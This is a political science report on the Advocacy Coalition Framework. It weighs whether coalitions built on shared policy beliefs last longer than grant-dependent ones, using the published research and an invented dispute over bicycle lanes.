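# Shared Beliefs or Grant Money: What the Advocacy Coalition Framework Says About Which Coalitions Last

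## The framework, its terms and the question

The American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the Advocacy Coalition Framework in the 1980s to explain how public policy changes over long periods. Its central idea is that people who want to influence policy on a topic form alliances, called advocacy coalitions, with others who share their basic beliefs about it. According to the framework, these shared beliefs also tend to keep a coalition together, often for a decade or more.

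Many political alliances, including a good number that work on the risks of artificial intelligence, also run on money from foundations and other donors. Their members may believe in the cause, need the grant, or both. Do alliances that rest on shared beliefs outlast those that rest on grants? The framework offers a fairly clear expectation about the first kind and almost none about the second, so its terms need some care before anyone can compare the two.

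### Where the framework came from

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith started from several complaints about the policy research of their day, which Weible and Nohrstedt set out in *The advocacy coalition framework*. The standard model was the policy cycle, in which a problem reaches the agenda, government adopts a policy, officials carry it out, and someone evaluates the result. This describes the order of events but not their causes. Research on how officials carry out policy had split into a top-down and a bottom-up camp, and neither satisfied Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith. They also thought scholars took too little account of scientific and technical information and stopped following policies too early to see what became of them. They wanted a more realistic model of a person than the rational actor of microeconomics.

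Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith assume that people have goals but a limited capacity to take in information, so they filter it through their existing beliefs. They also assume, borrowing from prospect theory in psychology, that people remember losses better than gains. Together, these tendencies lead people to exaggerate the power and malice of their opponents, which Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith call the "devil shift". The devil shift affects how long alliances last, because people who think they face a strong and wicked enemy have a reason to stay close to their allies. Weible and Ingold (2018) argue in *What are advocacy coalitions and why do they matter?* that threat is the main reason coalitions persist, since members stay active because they expect the other side to win if they stop.

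The approach is a framework in a fairly strict sense. It supplies assumptions and a common vocabulary, while narrower theories supply testable hypotheses about coalitions, learning and policy change. The durability of coalitions was always a secondary concern, which mattered because it helped to explain why a policy can stay the same for years and then change. *Why advocacy coalitions matter and practical insights about them* (Weible and Cairney, 2022) counts more than 400 publications on the framework over some thirty years, and *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025) adds eleven case studies.

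### Subsystems and beliefs

In an invented but ordinary dispute, a city council is considering protected bicycle lanes that would replace customer parking on the main shopping street. The supporters are a cycling campaign, a parents' association, a public health researcher at the local university, an official in the city's transport department and the owners of the bicycle shops. The shopkeepers' association, a motorists' club, two councillors and a newspaper columnist oppose the lanes.

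All these people belong to one policy subsystem, meaning the people and organisations trying to influence one policy topic in one territory. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, define its boundaries by topic (here, the use of street space), territory (the city) and the set of actors. Earlier American research had concentrated on the "iron triangle" of legislative committees, interest groups and government agencies, but Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith deliberately counted anyone who tries to shape the outcome, including the researcher and the columnist. Residents who only sign a petition are a marginal case. Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues (2025), in their literature review *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation*, class such citizens as supporters rather than members.

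A subsystem never has clear boundaries. The city's street policy, for example, falls under national road law and overlaps with local health policy. Some subsystems are nascent, meaning that the issue is new, few policies exist and beliefs have not settled. Most of the research concerns mature subsystems.

The framework sorts beliefs into three tiers. Deep core beliefs are general values that a person applies to every policy topic, such as a view on how far government may limit individual choice for the common good. Policy core beliefs are basic value commitments and causal views about one topic as a whole. In the street dispute, one side holds that streets exist for everyone who uses them and that car traffic causes most of the injuries. The other holds that a shopping street's survival depends on whether customers can drive to it. Secondary aspects are narrower beliefs, such as whether to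 separate the lane with a kerb or with paint, which block to rebuild first, and which budget to use.

The framework explains coalitions mainly through their members' shared policy core beliefs. These beliefs are specific enough to divide people on a given topic and, the framework assumes, deep enough that people rarely give them up. *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies* (Satoh, Gronow and colleagues, 2025) describes shared policy beliefs as the assumed "glue" of coalitions.

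The line between the second and third tiers is hard to draw. Satoh and colleagues give the example of nuclear energy. As a means of cutting emissions, it looks like a policy instrument and so a secondary matter, but in many countries people fight over it as a question of values, which makes it more like part of the policy core. Satoh and colleagues therefore look for the beliefs that divide a subsystem and treat those as the core, instead of fixing the core in advance.

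The choice of method can change the finding. Suppose the parents' association wants the lanes but would like to keep half of the parking. A researcher who counts parking as an instrument will report a united coalition that disagrees over details. Another, who sees that the whole city is arguing about parking, will treat it as part of the core and report a split. Any claim that an alliance does or does not share core beliefs is uncertain for this reason, including claims about alliances that depend on grants.

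### What makes a coalition

An advocacy coalition is a set of actors who both share policy core beliefs and coordinate their political activity to a nontrivial degree over time. The public health researcher may agree with everything the cycling campaign publishes, but if she never adjusts her own activities to what the campaign is doing, she is a sympathiser and not a member.

Coordination is weak when actors exchange information or adjust their own behaviour to suit a shared goal, as when the campaign delays its petition by a month so that it comes out with the researcher's injury figures. It is strong when they develop and carry out a plan together, for instance by meeting every second week, dividing the councillors among themselves and agreeing on who speaks at the hearing. Weak coordination takes little effort and leaves few traces, so an observer who looks only for letterheads and joint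 statements will miss much of it.

In *Sharpening Advocacy Coalitions*, Weible, Ingold and colleagues (2020) give a coalition five attributes: policy actors, shared beliefs, coordination, resources and stability. They use these to describe an ideal type and several subtypes for alliances that fall short of it in some respect.

The resources have a list of their own. Weible and Nohrstedt give six:

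- formal legal authority to make policy decisions (the transport official has some of this, and a friendly councillor has more)
- public opinion
- information, such as the injury figures
- mobilizable supporters, the people who will turn up on bicycles outside the town hall
- money
- skilful leadership

Money is one of six resources, and it may not be the most useful one for the street coalition. A majority on the council would help it more than a large budget.

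Actors who join forces briefly for a single goal need not agree on the policy core. Researchers call such an alliance a coalition of convenience, or sometimes an ephemeral coalition. If the council proposed a multi-storey car park, the cycling campaign and a taxpayers' league might oppose it together, the campaign because it would bring more cars and the league because it would cost too much. They would have no reason to keep working together once the council dropped the plan.

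Satoh and colleagues reasonably expect such alliances to be short-lived, but they say so only in passing. Their data show who coordinates with whom in the climate policy of nine countries. They do not show how long either sort of alliance lasts. The expectation also does not carry straight over to alliances that depend on grants. A coalition of convenience naturally ends when its members win or lose on the one thing they all wanted. A grant has an end date too, but the funder can renew it, so an alliance of people who agree on little could in principle last as long as somebody pays.

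### The five hypotheses about coalitions

Weible and Nohrstedt list five hypotheses about what coalitions are like and how they develop. In plain words, with the street dispute filled in:

1. When a major controversy turns on policy core beliefs, the line-up of allies and opponents stays fairly stable for about a decade. The groups that fight over this street will be on the same sides when the next street comes up, and the one after that.
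2. Members of a coalition agree substantially on the policy core and less on secondary aspects. The campaign and the parents agree that the street needs lanes, and argue about kerbs.
3. Actors give up secondary aspects before they admit to weaknesses in the policy core. If the first lane fails to reduce injuries, its supporters will blame the paint.
4. Within a coalition, administrative agencies usually take more moderate positions than the interest groups allied with them. The transport official will ask for a trial on two blocks.
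5. Leaders of purposive groups are more constrained in the beliefs and positions they express than leaders of material groups.

The fifth distinguishes two kinds of group. A purposive group, such as the cycling campaign, organises around a cause, and a material group, such as the bicycle shops, organises around its members' economic interests. The difference plausibly arises because people joined the campaign for what it stands for, so a chair who concedes in public that lanes hardly matter may soon have no members. The shop owners' spokesman has more freedom to change position. If the council offered a subsidy for electric bicycles in place of the lanes, he could accept it without losing his members' support.

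Pechmann and Hinkel (2026) dispute this in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*. Their evidence is a single but informative case, the clearance of wartime munitions dumped off the German coast. Each type of actor there could be constrained on beliefs of its own type and was more flexible when it took up beliefs of the other type. That would mean the campaign's chair can talk quite freely about shop turnover, and the shop owners' spokesman about children's safety.

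The first hypothesis matters most for the question of which alliances last. It predicts that alliances will be stable during a major controversy when the policy core is in dispute, not that every alliance of like-minded people will hold. Weible and Nohrstedt call the evidence on these hypotheses mixed, with some members staying and others defecting. In *Advocacy Coalitions*, Weible and Henry caution that the standard picture of a long-lived coalition of varied but like-minded actors fits best in advanced democracies, on established issues, amid intense and sustained conflict. They think this picture has begun to limit research.

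Dowding is a harsher critic in *The advocacy coalition framework*, regarding the framework as largely descriptive and most of its hypotheses as relatively trivial, yet still with little empirical confirmation. The charge of triviality has some force against the second hypothesis, because researchers who identify a coalition by its shared policy core beliefs will almost certainly find that its members agree on the policy core. The charge is weaker against the first hypothesis, because the definition of a coalition does not guarantee that the sides will stay the same for ten years.

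The way a coalition is defined can bias a study of which ones last. Weible and colleagues include stability among a coalition's attributes, and *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), a literature scan for the Public Welfare Foundation, an American grant-maker, defines advocacy coalitions as long-term alliances. Anyone who studies only the alliances that lasted long enough to meet such a definition will conclude that such alliances last. A fair comparison has to start with alliances as they form, before anyone knows which will survive, and include those whose members turn out to share very little.

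### Money as a resource and money as a reason

The framework lists money fifth among a coalition's resources. Weible and Nohrstedt note that access to resources should, in theory, help coalitions form and maintain themselves, although researchers had only recently begun to examine this. Funding is also one of nine conditions that favour a negotiated agreement between opposing coalitions. In all of this, the coalition already exists and spends the money on things like a traffic survey, a lawyer or a series of advertisements.

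Money can also be the reason members take part at all. Suppose a health foundation pays the parents' association each year to attend the coalition's meetings and sign its letters. The association is mainly concerned with school meals and would not take part without the money. The framework has no hypothesis about coalitions whose members, like this association, coordinate because a funder pays them to.

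Wesche and colleagues observe that the early framework treated matching beliefs as the main driver of coordination, while later work also gives weight to other factors. Ingold and colleagues include material self-interest and the resources of potential partners among these factors. The teaching page of the International Public Policy Association (IPPA) goes further, stating that it remains unclear whether a coalition needs shared core beliefs to form. A second review for the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) lists the availability of resources as one of six variables that help coalitions form, alongside ideological alignment, existing ties, key actors, outside shocks and the political setting. Such lists establish that money matters in some way, but not what happens to an alliance after money has brought it together.

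Pechmann and Hinkel make the most developed proposal. They argue that studies using the framework concentrate on beliefs about the good of society and neglect financial gain and political influence as motives. They therefore add "material beliefs" to the framework's hierarchy, meaning beliefs directed at short-term benefits for the actor or the actor's own group. In the munitions case, these beliefs first helped keep policy unchanged. Later, as private interests aligned with environmental goals, actors with private interests and actors with environmental goals joined in coalitions that pressed for systematic clearance. Self-interest can therefore help or hinder an alliance, depending on which outcome benefits the actors.

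Still, gaining from the policy differs from being paid to take part. The bicycle shops profit only if the city builds the lanes, so they have a stake in winning, whereas the parents' association receives its grant whether or not the city builds them. Depending on grants also does not make a group material in the framework's sense, since a charity can be wholly devoted to its cause and unable to pay next month's rent without its funder.

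This report therefore adds the term "grant-dependent coalition", which Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith do not use, for a coalition in which some or most members coordinate because a funder pays for it. In a belief-based coalition, most members would keep coordinating without payment because they share policy core beliefs. Under the framework's own definition, a grant-dependent alliance whose members do not share those beliefs would not be an advocacy coalition, however active it was. To compare the two types, this report uses "coalition" slightly more broadly than the framework does.

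Both definitions depend on what members would do without the money, which can't be determined from a budget. Suppose the health foundation pays for the street coalition's coordinator, surveys and meeting room. If the grant ended and the members kept meeting in somebody's kitchen, the coalition was belief-based all along, as well as grant-funded. An alliance in the next city with the same budget and slogans might break up within a month of losing its grant.

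Mixed cases are probably common. If seven of ten member groups would stay without payment and three would leave, the coalition is mostly belief-based but partly grant-dependent. A member may also want to stay but be unable to. The cycling campaign may believe in the lanes as firmly as ever and still drop out when it can no longer pay the one employee who went to the meetings. From outside, this looks the same as the departure of a group that came only for the money. But the cycling campaign may well return when it finds new funds from any source, while the other group will return only if someone pays it to attend.

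### What it means for a coalition to last

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) treats longevity separately from formation and success. This is useful because a coalition can last twenty years without winning, or win in its first year and disband. But longevity has at least three meanings.

A coalition can last in three senses. First, it can keep the same members. This sense is closest to the framework's first hypothesis, which concerns the line-up of allies and opponents. Weible and Nohrstedt also list membership stability among the field's basic descriptive questions. Second, its coordination can continue, whoever does the coordinating. The parents who founded the association will leave it as their children grow up, and others will replace them at meetings. Third, it can survive as a formal organisation, with a name, a bank account and a director.

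Either the organisation or the coordination can easily outlast the other. Suppose the street coalition registered as the Safe Streets Alliance, and the foundation withdrew after five years. The Alliance gives up its office and dismisses its director, but the campaign and the transport official go on warning each other about the council's plans. The organisation has ended, while the coordination continues in its weak form. Alternatively, the Alliance might find another donor and keep its website up to date while its members stop answering its letters.

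Weible and Ingold describe an advocacy coalition as an informal network of allies, so an office closing is not by itself evidence against the view that shared beliefs make coalitions last. In *Advocacy coalitions as political organizations*, Nohrstedt and Heinmiller (2024) find that scholars have mostly identified and described coalitions while neglecting what they do as political organisations, and that several core assumptions about them have not yet been tested empirically.

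The choice among the three measures can bias the comparison. Grants pay for offices and salaries, so a count of surviving organisations tends to favour the alliances with the steadiest donors, whatever their members believe. A count of unchanged members may be too strict a test for all alliances. Continued coordination is the fairest measure, since both shared beliefs and grants could sustain it, but it is the hardest to observe.

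Weible and Nohrstedt recommend looking at a period of ten years or more, but a single grant may run for only two or three. An alliance in the third year of its first grant may have all its members and be busy with joint work. This would not show whether beliefs or grant money held it together, because both kinds of alliance would look the same at that point. They should start to look different after the last payment.

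## The view that shared beliefs hold coalitions together

If shared beliefs hold a coalition together, the street coalition should change little after the last payment. The cycling campaign, the researcher and the transport official would have less to spend on surveys and leaflets, but they would still want the lanes, still think that cars cause most of the injuries, and still expect the motorists' club at the next hearing. In *The Advocacy Coalition Framework: Revisions and Relevance for Europe* (1998), Sabatier called policy core beliefs the "fundamental 'glue' of coalitions", a phrase that researchers still repeat.

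Sabatier thought the American fight over guns suited the framework particularly well because its coalitions are clearly defined and conflict over beliefs drives it at several levels of government. After a mass shooting, supporters of gun control blame the easy availability of weapons, while their opponents blame mental illness, bad parenting or violent video games. Each explanation leads to a different policy, so the two sides line up in much the same way every time. But the gun lobby also has plenty of money, so the case illustrates the belief view but is weak evidence for it.

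The argument has three premises. People's core beliefs change slowly, working with someone who shares them takes less effort, and the devil shift makes people fear what will happen if they stop working together. If all three hold, allies in a serious dispute should stay allied for a decade or more. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith developed the second premise only in the late 1990s, largely in reply to the American political scientist Edella Schlager, who had asked why people with the same beliefs should act together at all.

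### Core beliefs change slowly

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expect core beliefs to last mainly because people filter new information through them. It is also hard to learn from experience in politics. Schlager's *Policy making and collective action* (1995) summarises Sabatier's reasons: policy performance is hard to measure, researchers can run few controlled experiments, and opponents do what they can to obscure the results. Suppose takings on the shopping street fall by a tenth in the year after the lanes open. The shopkeepers will blame the lanes, the campaign will blame online shopping, and it may take years of figures to show who was right.

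One objection is that an organisation may keep stating the same belief because its interests have stayed the same. An oil company that earned money from offshore drilling in both 1970 and 1985 would probably have told a legislative committee in both years that drilling was safe. We can't infer from these statements that the belief explains the company's behaviour.

The framework's answer to this objection is that researchers should find out what people believe instead of assuming what they want. Schlager regards this as a significant difference from approaches that take interests as given. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't fully meet the objection, because researchers mostly learn what organisations believe from their public statements, and organisations have reasons to say what suits them. A charity might say what its funder likes to hear, in which case its stated beliefs could stay steady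 for as long as the grants continue.

### Similar beliefs make coordination cheaper

Even if nobody's beliefs ever changed, people who agree might not keep working together. If the council builds the lanes, everyone can use them, including supporters who stayed at home. This creates a collective action problem, because each supporter is tempted to leave the work to the others, and if they all do, none will attend the hearing. Schlager complained that the framework described the content and structure of beliefs in great detail but did not explain why like-minded people form a coalition or how they maintain it.

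To fill the gap, Schlager turned to the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who had studied how people manage shared resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, through voluntary organisations of their own. On Ostrom's account, people are more likely to start cooperating under these conditions:

- most of them think they will be worse off unless something changes
- the change would affect them in similar ways
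- they care about benefits that come later
- they can inform themselves, change the rules and enforce them at low cost
- they trust one another and expect favours to be returned
- they are few, and the same people stay involved

Keeping a coalition going takes more than shared beliefs. Members' benefits have to bear some relation to their contributions, and someone has to notice and respond when a member breaks an agreement. Beliefs about policy play little part in either.

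Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith replied that shared beliefs make cooperation easier. People who see a problem in the same way agree on a plan faster, trust each other's information more readily, and worry less that an ally will change sides. Many members also need to coordinate only weakly, which takes almost no effort.

This reply covers the common judgement, the trust and the cost of information from Ostrom's list, but not fair shares. If the cycling campaign does nearly all the work and the parents' association gets its picture in the newspaper, the campaign may well leave, even though its beliefs about streets haven't changed. Shared beliefs also don't help members decide what to do about one that promised forty volunteers and sent three. The premise is therefore more convincing for loose alliances than for close ones that need long hours from every member. A grant for a paid coordinator would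 probably also make the most difference in close alliances.

How much shared beliefs ease cooperation also depends on whether people know who agrees with them. Ingold and colleagues point out that unsettled beliefs in a nascent subsystem make it harder to find like-minded partners. Actors become experts on a new issue only gradually, and the longer they stay involved, the better they can align their core and secondary beliefs with each other and with their allies' beliefs. On a new topic, shared beliefs may not make cooperation much easier until people have argued about it for some years.

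### The devil shift makes it costly to stop

The third premise is that the devil shift makes members overestimate how bad defeat would be, and this fear makes them slower to leave the coalition. A rough inequality, which is not Sabatier's own, helps show how this fits with the premise about costs.

Suppose a member thinks it will lose *L* if the opponents win, and that its own participation reduces the chance of this by *p*. If the cost of taking part is *c*, the member has a reason to continue as long as

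*p* × *L* > *c*

Shared beliefs lower *c*, and the devil shift raises *L*. A grant adds a payment *g*, so the member continues as long as *p* × *L* + *g* is greater than *c*. Most members of a belief-based coalition continue even when *g* is zero, but a group that attends only because a foundation pays it leaves as soon as the payments stop.

The weakness in this premise is that the devil shift acts on *L*, while the collective action problem comes from *p*, which is small for most members of a large coalition. If the parents' association believes that its presence makes no difference, it will not come to the meeting just because the opponent seems more frightening. Exaggerating the opponents' power could even reduce *p*, because someone who is convinced that the motorists' club controls the whole council may see no point in turning up.

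Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith could reply that *p*, like *L*, is a perception. People who are angry about an issue may overestimate both their own importance and their opponents' wickedness. That seems plausible for activists, but less so for a government agency with many other responsibilities.

Fear of an opponent can also unite people who share few beliefs. Ingold and colleagues list having the same opponents, along with shared beliefs, among the things that bring actors together in new subsystems. Defenders of the belief view can reasonably reply that a coalition of convenience, like the one against the car park, loses its common enemy when the dispute ends, while shared beliefs lead people to fear the same opponents repeatedly.

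But the argument then depends on continuing conflict. If the shopkeepers' association gave up and the motorists' club dissolved, *L* would fall for every member of the street coalition, and some would leave even though their beliefs had not changed. The framework's first hypothesis allows for this because it covers only major controversies. A belief-based coalition may therefore not last if it has won or never had a serious opponent.

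### Do people work with those who agree with them?

Researchers have most often tested one part of this argument, the belief homophily hypothesis. Belief homophily is the tendency of actors to coordinate with others who hold similar beliefs. In Ingold and colleagues' version, the probability that an actor chooses a particular partner is proportional to how similar their beliefs are. The hypothesis is about how actors choose partners, so confirming it would not show how long their alliances last.

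The usual rival to this view is resource dependency theory, according to which organisations form ties with those who control the resources they need. As Weible (2005) explains in *Beliefs and Perceived Influence in a Natural Resource Conflict*, organisations cannot produce everything they need to survive, so they have to get some of it from others, and influential organisations control most of those resources. The weaker party then has to enter an unequal relationship with the stronger one, whether or not the two agree.

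Weible tested the two ideas against each other in a conflict over marine protected areas off California, where the state would restrict or ban fishing. He surveyed participants about their beliefs, who they worked with and who they thought had influence. If the belief view is right, people should name partners who share their policy core beliefs, and if resource dependency is right, they should name those they consider influential. Shared beliefs predicted people's choice of partners better than perceived influence did. However, the belief view ought to do well in a dispute this bitter, with people's livelihoods at stake.

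A larger study, *Ideology, power, and the structure of policy networks* (Henry, 2011), used survey data on policy elites in five regional planning subsystems in California (N=506). Its method was egocentric, meaning that it starts from each respondent's own ties to other people. Henry found that people tended to form working relationships with those who shared their beliefs and to systematically avoid those who did not. The avoidance is a separate finding because people could prefer like-minded partners and still work with opponents when it was useful.

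Power also played a limited role in Henry's data. Across the networks as a whole, people did not seek out influential partners, but they may have done so among people who shared their ideology. Henry presents this only as a possibility. If this is right, people limit their choice of partners to those who share their beliefs, and influence affects whom they choose within that group. In the street dispute, the parents' association would not join the motorists' club however well connected the club was, but of several groups that want the lanes, it might prefer the one with a friend on the council.

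*Belief systems and social capital as drivers of policy network structure* (Henry, Lubell and McCoy, 2011) surveyed people involved in land-use and transport planning in four regions of California and found coalitions of actors with similar beliefs. But it attributed part of the structure to policy brokers, who hold coalitions together by building ties in which a partner's partner becomes a partner too. So some working relationships exist because somebody made an introduction, and a coalition might lose them if that person left.

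*Political Homophily and Collaboration in Regional Planning Networks*, by Gerber, Henry and Lubell, found that two local governments were more likely to collaborate if their residents voted similarly and had similar party allegiances. This result is harder to interpret as evidence about policy core beliefs in particular, because party allegiance is closer to deep core beliefs than to beliefs about planning, and places that vote alike are often similar in other ways, such as income or density.

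All four studies come from California, three concern regional planning, and Henry and Lubell appear repeatedly among the researchers, so they are not four independent confirmations of the hypothesis. Researchers have also studied it elsewhere, and Ingold and colleagues say it has "broad empirical support". Yet Kammerer and Ingold (2025), in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*, describe the existing results as mixed, even though Karin Ingold is an author of both texts. The level of conflict helps reconcile the two assessments. Kammerer and Ingold think beliefs matter a good deal where conflict is high, while hierarchy and power seem to matter more in more collaborative settings, such as those that Calanni and colleagues studied.

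### Which comes first

A more basic limitation of the Californian surveys is that each shows only who worked with whom at about the time people answered the questions. If the campaign and the parents' association agree and cooperate, a single survey cannot show whether they started cooperating because they agreed or came to agree after years of cooperating.

Kammerer and Ingold tried to separate the two by following Swiss climate policy over almost two decades. They took working relationships from surveys in 2004–05, 2010–11 and 2022. For beliefs, they coded organisations' written submissions to government consultations in 2004, 2009 and 2022, using the same seven policy core beliefs each time and a changing list of secondary aspects, such as particular carbon levies. Using separate sources was a good decision, because people who report their beliefs and who they work with in the same questionnaire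 may make the two seem to match more closely than they do.

Kammerer and Ingold then fitted a statistical model in which actors change their relationships one at a time, and in which beliefs and relationships can affect each other. Similar beliefs made a working relationship more likely (estimate 1.13, standard error 0.37). This means that an actor looking for a new partner was about three times as likely to choose one with highly similar beliefs as an otherwise identical one without them. They found no evidence that actors preferred influential partners. They also found that working together led actors to agree more, an effect that Henry, Dietz and Sweeney (2021) had also looked for in American environmental policy.

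So far this supports the belief view, and Switzerland is a demanding test of it. Swiss politics encourages opponents to work together and compromise, so one might expect beliefs to matter less there than in the United States.

Sabatier thought that shared policy core beliefs in particular held coalitions together, but Kammerer and Ingold found no sign that these beliefs bound organisations more strongly than others did. When they ran the model on policy core beliefs alone, the effect was 1.18. For secondary aspects alone it was 1.38, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Organisations that agreed about a particular levy were about as likely to work together as organisations that agreed about the role of the state in climate policy.

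Kammerer and Ingold suggest that agreement on the core starts coordination and agreement on secondary aspects then sustains it. That would change the explanation of which alliances last, because people are supposed to give up secondary aspects most easily. However, their estimates are averages over the whole period, so the order of events is an interpretation they did not test.

### Do the line-ups hold?

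Researchers have mostly relied on public testimony as evidence for the argument's conclusion that allies stay allied for a decade or more. Organisations that care about a policy tend to testify before legislative committees repeatedly, and the transcripts survive. A researcher can code what each organisation said, group those that said similar things, and check whether the groups have the same members years later.

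Jenkins-Smith, St. Clair and Woods (1991), in *Explaining Change in Policy Subsystems*, applied this approach to stability and defection in the American dispute over leasing the seabed to oil companies. Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair continued the work in a 1993 study covering 1969 to 1986. Schlager reports that they found two stable and diametrically opposed coalitions, one of environmental groups and the other of oil companies. The coalitions disagreed about leasing, environmental regulation and how much say the coastal states should have. The division lasted through two oil crises and several changes of president.

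The federal agencies, by contrast, stood between the two coalitions, moving closer to the environmentalists at some times and to the oil companies at others. According to Schlager, these shifts coincided with large events outside the subsystem, such as the election of President Carter and the oil crises of 1973–74 and 1979–80. That fits the framework's hypothesis that agencies take more moderate positions than their allies. It also means that the stable members were organisations with strong and permanent reasons to stay where they were, such as oil companies, which were very unlikely to join the environmentalists whatever they believed.

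Schlager's more serious complaint was that Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair called these groups coalitions because their members expressed similar beliefs, without evidence that the members did anything together. The framework's own definition of an advocacy coalition requires both. Seventeen years of similar testimony shows that the two camps kept disagreeing, but the environmental groups' testimony would look much the same whether or not they worked together.

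In *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process*, Zafonte and Sabatier (2004) began by asking why some researchers had found short-lived coalitions and others long-lived ones. They suspected that this was because few researchers had studied coalitions systematically over long periods, and most had not distinguished disputes over fundamental interests from disputes over secondary ones. An alliance over a tax deadline, for example, would naturally have a different lifespan from one over the role of government.

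To address both, they analysed testimony about car pollution in the United States from 1963 to 1989. The coalitions were stable, as Sabatier had predicted, but Zafonte and Sabatier found little support for the idea that broad beliefs are steadier than narrow ones. This is a problem for the belief view, especially because one of the framework's founders reported it. If people hold on to their opinions about exhaust standards as firmly as to their opinions about the environment, the framework's explanation for the coalitions' stability is incomplete. Together with the Swiss results, this finding suggests that agreement matters for alliances, but that the ranking of beliefs into tiers matters less than Sabatier thought.

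*The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* (Collantes, 2006) examined what carmakers, environmental groups and others said between 1990 and 2004 at the state's regular reviews of a rule requiring manufacturers to sell cars without exhaust emissions. Groups of organisations with similar beliefs persisted to some extent, though less than earlier studies had reported. Collantes also concluded that competition within the car industry tended to prevent the manufacturers from colluding. They shared a regulator and a problem, but each could gain from building a better electric car than the others.

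It is hard to say whether Collantes's results contradict the framework's first hypothesis, because the hypothesis doesn't specify how many defections would count against it. As Schlager quotes it, the line-up "tends to be rather stable over periods of a decade or so". If a third of the organisations changed sides in fourteen years, supporters and critics of the framework could reasonably disagree about whether the line-up had been "rather stable".

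The Swiss data are more useful on this point because they record working relationships as well as opinions at several dates. About 10 percent of the working relationships that Kammerer and Ingold recorded in either the first or the second survey appear in both. For the second and third surveys, the figure is 36 percent. The same calculation for pairs of organisations with very similar beliefs gives 27 and 37 percent. Shared beliefs were thus more stable than working relationships between the first and second surveys, and about equally stable between the second and third.

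These numbers are low for a theory about lasting alliances, but some of the apparent turnover must reflect who answered the surveys. The three surveys cover 29, 47 and 36 actors, and 79 different ones in total, so no more than 16 can have been in all three. The measure of similar beliefs is also relative. Kammerer and Ingold counted the most similar quarter of pairs at each date, so two organisations could drop out of that quarter without changing their minds, because others had moved closer together. Even with generous allowances for these problems, the data show that organisations can keep agreeing for years while many of their working relationships end. Schlager had raised this possibility in 1995.

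The evidence is quite strong that people choose partners who agree with them, at least in conflicts, and reasonably good that political camps stay recognisable for a decade or two. It is weaker on whether the members of a camp keep working together over that time.

None of these researchers compared belief-based coalitions with grant-dependent ones. Weible and Henry tested perceived influence as a rival explanation, but it is a poor measure of funding. A foundation may pay for half the groups in a network without any respondent considering it influential. Testimony records can also miss the effect of a lost grant. A group that could no longer afford to send anyone to Washington would probably disappear from the record, and a researcher who tracked only the groups that kept testifying would not count it as a loss to the coalition.

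Funding could also produce some of the pattern the surveys found, because foundations usually choose grantees whose views they like. If a foundation picks ten groups that all want bicycle lanes and pays them to meet once a month, a survey will show that groups with similar beliefs work together.

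## The view that resources and mutual dependence hold coalitions together

On the resource view, an alliance lasts as long as its members need what they get from it. Suppose those ten groups would never have met without the foundation's money and would stop meeting if it ended. They do agree about bicycle lanes, but they come to the meeting every month because of the funding.

The American organisational scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik gave this idea its standard form in 1978 as resource dependency theory. They argued that one organisation depends more on another the more it needs the resource, the more freely the other can decide who gets it, and the fewer alternative suppliers there are. A cycling campaign that gets half its income from one foundation is in a weaker position than one that gets the same sum from two thousand members, because no single member can close the campaign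 by leaving.

Weible counts information and the ability to make decisions as resources, along with money. In the street dispute, the campaign would cultivate the transport official because he drafts the plans, even if he disliked cyclists, and the shopkeepers' association would cultivate him for the same reason. If this view is right, a map of who works with whom should show many ties to a few holders of money, information and authority, with opponents often sharing the same contacts. If the belief view is right, the map should show two camps with few ties between them.

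The two views also differ on whether an organisation looks for partners that share its beliefs, as belief homophily suggests, or partners that have resources it lacks, as dependence suggests. Two cycling campaigns with plenty of volunteers and no money may agree about everything and still be of little use to each other. Either would gain more from a law firm that takes cases without charge, even if the firm didn't share its views on parking.

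### Who pays for coordination

The best argument for the resource view is the collective action problem, in which each supporter is tempted to leave the work to the others. Schlager shows that the effort needed to organise rises steeply as members coordinate more closely.

At the lowest level, members only have to agree on what the problem is and what policy to ask for. Even this can fail, because a policy that helps every member rarely helps them all equally. A bike lane that ends at the school is good for the parents' association but useless to a bicycle shop two blocks further on. A joint lobbying strategy takes more effort, since members have to divide the work and make sure nobody undermines it. The most demanding of Schlager's examples is a peak association, an umbrella body that reconciles its members' interests, does its own policy research and monitors what they do.

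Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith reply that shared beliefs create trust and that much coordination requires almost no resources. This reply works well at the lowest level, and some experimental evidence also supports it at higher levels. Schlager cites experiments in which people contributed more to a common fund than self-interest would predict, and more still when they could talk to each other first. In an experiment by Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes, groups in which everyone had promised to cooperate contributed substantially more than groups in which only some had, even though each person would have done better by breaking the promise.

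So people do sometimes make sacrifices for a group because they think it is right. But the participants in that experiment made a single decision, whereas a peak association needs its members to keep their promises for years, through changes of staff and competing demands on their time. The framework's reply therefore does not resolve the objection for strong coordination. Shared beliefs may explain why members want a joint office, but they still need money to rent one.

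Schlager thinks that collective action problems are much less daunting among people who share beliefs. Schlager also adds a hypothesis to the framework, that coalitions are more likely to last if they meet Ostrom's conditions of fair shares and monitoring, and if the main beneficiaries of their work are identifiable and belong to the coalition. A coalition could meet these conditions without outside money, though monitoring takes staff time that small groups often lack.

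One member can also solve the problem by paying for nearly everything. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" when one or a few actors value the outcome enough to bear most or all of the cost themselves. In the street coalition, that member could be a large bicycle retailer, or a foundation that cares about road safety and pays ten other groups to help. The funder may act entirely from belief, while only the grantees depend on money. Such an alliance could last for decades if the funder stays committed, or end when the foundation appoints a new director.

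### Three different bonds

The word "resources" covers at least three reasons to stay in a coalition, which researchers often fail to distinguish. Members may need something from one another, they may profit from the policy they are campaigning for, or an outside funder may pay them to take part.

The inequality from the previous section helps to separate them. There, a member continued as long as its expected effect on the outcome, *p* × *L*, plus any grant *g*, was greater than the cost *c*. Let *m* be the value of what a member gets from its partners and would lose by leaving. It then continues as long as

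*p* × *L* + *m* + *g* > *c*

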